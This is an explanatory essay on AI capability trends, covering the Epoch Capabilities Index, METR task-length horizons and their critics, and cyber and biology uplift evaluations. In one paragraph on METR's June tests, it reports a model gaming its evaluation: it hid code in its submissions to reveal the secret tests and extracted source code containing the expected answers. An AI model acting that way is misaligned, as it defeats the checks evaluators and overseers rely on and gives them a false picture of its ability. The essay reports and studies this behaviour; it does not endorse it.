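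The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, which takes a hundred times the compute, the loss falls to about 1.81, and the part above *E* halves. Perplexity, the metric Pachocki proposed for industry-wide limits, is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, and it falls from 6.9 to 6.1. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases a hundredfold in less than three years.

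Engineers can predict the loss of a large training run well enough to justify paying for it, but they can't tell from the loss which abilities the model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular kind of chemical reasoning, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model's average loss would fall by less than 0.00005, too little to notice, even though it had nearly mastered the skill. These loss predictions also cover only pretraining, so engineers can't use them to predict what a model will learn from reinforcement learning or what it will do with tools.

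### Why researchers combine benchmarks

Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do, but Epoch AI finds that these tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get close to full marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A better successor could hardly score higher on either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that AI progress has outpaced evaluations in general.

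The ECI gets around this by linking tests together. If one model has taken an old benchmark and a newer one, and another has taken the newer one and the newest, a statistician can use the shared test to place both models and all three benchmarks on one scale. Epoch does this with 41 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

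where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is now the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

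Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at very different rates as models improve. The puzzle test ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI result might think AI had made a sudden leap.

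Saturation still makes Epoch's index less precise. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A score on the informative part of the scale places a hypothetical model at 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, whereas a score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4. Epoch needs a steady supply of harder tests to keep measuring the best models precisely.

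### The acceleration in 2024

Before 2024 the best ECI score rose slowly. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, scored 129. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the annual gain increased from 8.3 points to 15.5 in April 2024. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

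Epoch AI later separated reasoning models from earlier kinds and found that reasoning models gained 14 points a year, while the earlier kinds gained 6. In its data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5 (90% interval 159 to 166). Anthropic released it in June, and no model in the data from July or August beat it. Two months without a record is too short to show a slowdown, and the data did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The trend line reaches about 169 in early December.

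The faster rise coincides with a change in methods. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, to have models write out their reasoning, and to use more compute on each answer. Epoch can't separate the effects of these changes because they happened so close together. Faster growth in compute does not seem to be the cause, since a single rate of about fivefold a year fits the whole period since 2020.

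The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, using earlier results to predict later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But all three are based heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically.

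The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, had not accelerated. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have had little reason to train for. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could be hard to detect. Two straight lines fitted the other three measures best, but some curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well. There is therefore good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but only weak evidence that it is still speeding up.

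### Scores and danger

A higher ECI score shows that a model does better on benchmarks, which is not enough to establish the second premise. Epoch AI warns that an ECI score means nothing by itself and that other quantities need not rise in proportion to it. When Epoch launched the index, for instance, a five-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models could finish, but no one has worked out how many points correspond to a doubling of the harm a model could do.

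The index can also give a low score to a dangerous specialist, such as a model that was excellent at designing toxins but poor at everything else. Epoch publishes a separate index for cybersecurity, with tests that the general one leaves out. On that index, downloadable models match the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This delay matters for misuse because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded model.

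Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than ability. The ECI doesn't measure whether a model pursues its own aims or how well its safeguards work, so two models that both score 160 could pose very different risks.

So far, the rise in scores has not produced an obvious rise in harm to the public. Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They detected no increase in the share who had experienced cyber incidents. Three months is a short time, though, and people often do not know that someone has stolen their data.

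### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Training compute has grown twice as fast as the supply of chips, so the leading developers need a larger share of that supply each year. They have room to expand, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. But a company that started with 12.5% and doubled its share every year would have the entire supply after three years.

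Developers have put off this problem by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and the number of chips grew no faster than it does now, training compute would grow by a factor of roughly 3 to 3.5 a year.

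Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest data centre it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion were the largest site by then, the computing power of the largest site would have grown about 2.2-fold a year. A company could still do a bigger training run by linking several sites.

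Data centres also need electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that under governments' stated policies they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is roughly twice the 485 terawatt-hours of 2025. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which has a slightly lower total, projects that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple over the same five years, which is growth of about 25% a year. For AI computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year on that supply, computing per unit of electricity would have to double every year.

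Better software can provide some of that gain. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But the IEA does not expect electricity supply to rise much faster before 2030. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists shortages of gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Companies may need several years to overcome some of these shortages. The agency sees room for faster growth later, once investment eases them.

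Text is another limited input. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. In the scaling law, the third term stops shrinking when the amount of training data, *D*, stops growing, however many parameters a company adds. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, because the model produces its own attempts and developers need to supply only problems and a way to score them. The method works best for code and mathematics.

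Money may run short before any of these. If the cost of a training run keeps rising 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $43 billion in three years. Revenue and investment have kept up so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Much of the industry's expansion now depends on debt. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank considers this financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque, so trouble in one area could spread to others. It also thinks share prices still look high and depend on AI companies making the profits investors expect, according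 to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. If lenders lost confidence, construction could slow within months, although nearly finished sites would still add capacity.

Epoch nevertheless thinks current trends will probably continue through 2030. The IEA's figures make that look optimistic for the industry as a whole, but a few companies could stay on trend for some years by taking a larger share of the available chips and power.

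### How much a slowdown in compute would matter

Slower growth in training compute would reduce yearly gains in ECI score, which can be roughly estimated if capability depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5-fold, so effective compute grows 12.5-fold and the index gains 14 points. If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold a year, in line with the chip supply, the index would gain about 10 points a year. If training compute stopped growing, the gain would be about 5 points a year.

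Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because researchers need compute to test new methods. If they slowed in proportion, 2.5-fold growth in compute would produce a gain of about 8 points a year. That is close to the pace before 2024, so even if compute growth slowed sharply, capabilities would still rise about as fast as they did in the years leading up to GPT-4.

This calculation is weakest in assuming that the same growth in compute always produces the same gain in capability. Fivefold growth in compute accompanied a gain of 6 to 8 points a year before 2024 and about 14 afterwards. Another change of method could increase the gain again, but it could shrink if reinforcement learning has already delivered its easiest improvements.

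## Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the same work, which is a more familiar unit than the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's graph of time horizons the most famous chart in AI, and people who expect capabilities to keep rising fast often cite it.

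### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times professionals it hires from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

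The tasks take from a few seconds to 30 hours. The shortest are single steps, and longer ones include looking up a fact, writing a function and training a classifier. A program scores each result.

Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for attempts in which the model cheated, and rescore them where necessary. They then fit a curve to the model's results:

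logit *p* = *a* − *b* × log2(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in minutes, and logit *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). *a* reflects how well the model does on a one-minute task, and *b* is how much the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. The fit uses the *a* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of similar tasks counts for less, so a family of 16 has the weight of four unrelated tasks.

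At a 50% chance of success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero. The 50% horizon is therefore

*t*50 = 2^(*a*/*b*)

At 80% the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. Solving the same equation gives

*t*80 = 2^((*a* − 1.39)/*b*) = *t*50 × 2^(−1.39/*b*)

Suppose a model has an *a* of 5.54 and a *b* of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^9.23 minutes, or about ten hours. Its 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, or two hours. On the same curve, the model has an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour one. With a smaller *b*, the curve would be flatter and the gap between the two horizons wider.

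The same curve would put this model's 99% horizon at three minutes, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Thomas Kwa explains why in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026). Measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

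### What a ten-hour horizon means

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours, though many people think it means that a model can work alone for that long. The hours measure how hard the task is. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could run for days on easy work without having a long horizon. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

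A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An AI model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, which makes retrying less useful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. With independent attempts, a model with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. An attacker who can repeat a failed step still gains something from such a model, but less than that figure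 suggests.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on who bears the consequences of failure. In the discussion at *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, one contributor calls it transformative for a researcher who checks the output and discards the failures, but a disaster for a company that sends it straight to customers. Kwa agrees that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Burglars and hackers can often discard their failures too, so a 50% time horizon may matter for misuse even if it is useless to a bank.

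METR also cautions that its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour.

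METR revised its tasks in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and it more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. On the revised tasks it estimated these horizons:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
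| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but recent growth was faster. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since the start of 2023 and every 89 days since the start of 2024. On the older set of tasks, the figures were 165 and 109 days, so part of the apparent speed came from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made growth between them look faster. But growth sped up on both sets of tasks, around the time scores on the Epoch index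 began to rise faster.

An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, described the length of tasks that AI can complete as growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. It measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, and in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated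 these attempts. Bengio and colleagues had warned of this kind of tampering, so the cheating is also some evidence of misalignment.

In November 2026, METR published results from new, harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

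A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The comparison with the 27-hour figure is rough because that figure comes from different tasks. So far there is no sign of the slowdown that the online post predicted, although a trend fitted to many months of releases would show a slowdown late.

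### Doubts about the human times

All these figures depend on the human completion times being right. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that these times are badly wrong and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved".

Witkin mainly criticizes HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited its testers largely through its employees' professional network. The original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR paid the testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more. It also offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received the largest one. Many testers lacked the relevant background. On problems from METR's own code, METR's engineers were five to 18 times as fast as the testers.

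Witkin concludes that the horizons make AI look more capable than it is. If a model finishes a job that takes a tester five hours but an expert one hour, it has replaced one hour of an expert's work.

METR did not comment before Transformer published the essay, but its documents address most of these points. It agrees that its times are probably too long for experts who know the project, which is why it recommends the comparison with a new hire. Some of its other choices make the horizons too short. For example, METR leaves out failed attempts, even though a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that.

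ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that taking account of the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two testers could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's more important reply is that such errors hardly affect the trend. If every task is half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves, but the doubling time stays the same. At the current rate, AI would make up the difference in only 3.6 months. Kwa therefore considers the slope of the trend more important than the exact horizon of any model.

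Witkin answers that the errors may differ between tasks. An expert can't save much time on a one-minute job but may save days on a long one. In that case, METR would exaggerate the newest models' horizons the most and make progress look faster than it is.

In METR's January figures, horizons grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. If experts would do the long tasks five times as fast as METR's figures imply, and the short ones no faster, the doubling time would be 7.6 months. If they would do the long ones 18 times as fast, it would be almost 14 months. Even then, horizons would have grown about fivefold, but a company planning a safeguard would have nearly three times as long to build it.

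The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would distort the trend in the opposite direction from the one Witkin worries about. Kwa points out that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length would not change the long-run doubling time much. But Kwa also relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had measured times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November 2026 update are also mostly estimates.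 Witkin's objection therefore applies most strongly to recent measurements, on which the case for a 3.6-month doubling time depends.

### Too few long tasks

METR first reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks there is little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

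The intervals are wide because the results depend on which tasks METR happens to have, and about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and model attempts and working out the horizon each time. Alexander Barry examined the other uncertainties in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR (2026), and still judged the choice of tasks to be the most important.

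A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Witkin had warned that models might have seen many of the tasks or their solutions in training, because these were public. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15% of the current set, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all the drop came from a few AI research problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and Barry thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

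Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks may also inflate the horizons of the best models. Barry estimates that 80% of the experts' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, so the tasks with the longest estimates probably include many that the experts overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons by around 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

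Wide uncertainty intervals are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single release. They matter less for the long-run trend, because a factor-of-two uncertainty is small compared with the growth in task length from 3.5 minutes to more than a day.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, of the statistics department at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's public data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AIs up to May 2026.

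They kept the logistic curve but replaced log2(*t*) with a flexible function, *f*:

logit *p* = *a* − *b* × *f*(log2(*t*))

The function can bend anywhere, as long as difficulty never falls as length increases, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. Each AI has its own *a*, but they all share one *b*. In a more elaborate version, each task can also be harder or easier than its length suggests. This version allows for the fact that related tasks tend to be similarly hard and that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result.

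Difficulty rose with task length roughly in a straight line over most of the range, but it hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks was therefore close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by hiding about a fifth of the task families, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the hidden results. They repeated this until they had hidden every family once. Both versions of the curve predicted the results better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of the new estimates for those AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the bent and straight curves were almost the same.

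Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They note that METR's calculation never uses release dates, so it does not force the points to line up over time. They also used the elaborate version to calculate an ability score for each AI. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. METR's line therefore seems to track general ability at these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

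The flat stretch could still have made progress look too fast in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through it, but it can't explain the growth since then. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons grew from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months, and all of that growth was above the flat stretch. This rate is based on only two models with wide confidence intervals, but it is close to METR's latest estimate.

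Nobody knows the function's shape beyond about a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it may become flat again, in which case horizons could jump from days to weeks with little real improvement. It could also become steep, so that horizons stall while models keep getting better. They also found that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured human time. Their analysis takes METR's times and choice of tasks as given, so it doesn't address Witkin's criticism.

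### The choice of curve

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more radical objection, that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. This is partly right. If a test has ten tasks for every doubling of length, a model that solves ten more of them roughly doubles its horizon, so steady growth in the number of tasks solved looks like exponential growth in hours. But the method does not guarantee such steady growth, and the points would have levelled off if progress had stalled in 2025.

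More strangely, Barry found that the logistic curve can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model's results improve. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly succeed at very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail even at trivial ones, and the fitted curve becomes flatter to accommodate these failures. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

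Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. METR also corrected a mistake in its own fitting in March 2026, and the correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. None of these changes is large compared with a year of progress.

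It is harder to tell which curve best describes growth over time. In a February 2026 post that Nguyen and Fithian cite, Jonas Moss argued that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories, and that its 80% horizons are off by roughly a factor of ten. Barry's work doesn't support an error that large, since the reasonable alternatives changed the 80% horizons by at most a factor of two.

METR replies to Moss's doubt about the trajectory that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date). It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. But growth that will level off later looks exponential at first, as METR notes, so the absence of slowing is weak evidence about the future. The doubling time has also fallen from seven months to 3.6 since the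 original tests, so a single exponential no longer describes the whole record well. Moss's doubt therefore stands, because the data show fast growth so far but not whether it will continue at the same rate, speed up or level off.

### Clean tasks and work that needs judgement

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. They involve no colleagues or competitors, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment seldom changes unless the model changes it. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this in their original study by scoring tasks for "messiness". No model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result.

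METR agrees that performance drops in messier conditions, and has collected some of the best evidence for it. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR had agents work on issues from large open-source software projects. Its staff had first checked that the agents needed no private knowledge to solve them. The agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests judged it. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers said in March 2026 that they would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own records of work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest.

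Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels, and cites this in reply to critics who expected the trend to hold only for software. A field whose horizon is 64 times shorter than software's will reach software's present level in under two years if its horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, or in three and a half years if it doubles every seven months.

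However, the time a task takes humans does not always predict how difficult it is for AI. METR found that the two were only weakly related in tasks that involved understanding videos, and other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically useful work. OpenAI found that the price of jobs in a set of freelance software work, which should roughly reflect the hours they take, did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

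Automatic scoring is also a problem because it lets companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that closely resemble METR's. Kwa thinks the only way to avoid exaggerating the models' real performance is to build tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard.

For this reason METR has begun to test models on work that no program can score. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One task, a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a measurable result. Another used conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

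The November 2026 update included more tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are also improving at work that requires judgement, such as designing evaluations. METR rated the best evaluation designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These ratings cover only a few tasks and can't be converted into a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

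Designing evaluations is part of safety research, so these results lend some support to the third premise. If the difference persists, AI will improve faster at verifiable tasks, such as breaking into a computer, than at the research needed to guard against those abilities.

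## Tests that compare weaker and stronger models

Time horizons measure capability rather than danger. Researchers can check the second premise directly by giving weaker and stronger models the same test and seeing whether the stronger ones have more of a dangerous ability or a greater tendency to misbehave.

The choice of models limits what researchers can conclude from these tests. Models in one family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, share a design and training method, so a difference in behavior between a small one and a large one is probably due to size. Successive commercial models differ in size, training data, methods and safeguards, so if a newer one behaves worse, the cause may be greater capability or a mistake by its developer that the next release will correct.

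The test also has to be the right difficulty, because a test that is too hard hides differences between models just as a saturated one does.

### Breaking into computers

The strongest evidence that dangerous abilities are growing comes from computer security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, and it grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

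Scores on these expert tasks rose quickly in 2026. According to UK AISI figures reported by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 48.6% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview reached 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. The difference between the top two is within the margin of error.

UK AISI also measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model was left out, so the trend does not depend on one release. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the institute has few measured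 human times for those six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show the full extent of its ability.

These figures understate what the models can do, because UK AISI let them process only 2.5 million tokens of text per task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the same attacks with different amounts of computing power. Each time researchers multiplied the computing power by a given factor, performance rose by about the same amount, with no sign of a plateau. An attacker with more money can therefore get more out of a model, and a model that seems safe when tested with little computing power may not be safe with more.

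The attacks in that study targeted two simulated networks, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully and an industrial control system that takes seven. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete the industrial one, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had done worse, so abilities can jump even between versions of the same model.

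Both networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts inside them. UK AISI cautions that its results do not show how well models would do against real systems with active defences. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws first. In these tests, models' ability to attack has grown with each generation, but the damage attackers can do may have grown much less.

### Help with biology

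In biology, researchers usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Uplift trials are slow and expensive because they need human participants, and few compare one model with another.

The early trials found little evidence that language models would help attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists the results of past studies. In a 2024 exercise, 15 teams played attackers. Teams with a language model and the web did not do significantly better than teams with only the web (*p* = 0.64). Anthropic found no significant uplift from Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts the same year.

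Anthropic's 2025 trials of the Claude 4 models had a different result. People did 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4 as without it, and 2.53 times as well with the more capable Claude Opus 4, as the second premise predicts. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. But the ratios have no confidence intervals, and in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note that earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants. With groups that small, one or two talented people could account for the difference between the models.

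Zhang and colleagues ran a larger trial in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. Those who could use several frontier models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI were scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. All the written and multiple-choice answers came from ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it.

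UK AISI found a similar effect on planning. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than this ratio may suggest. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the rate.

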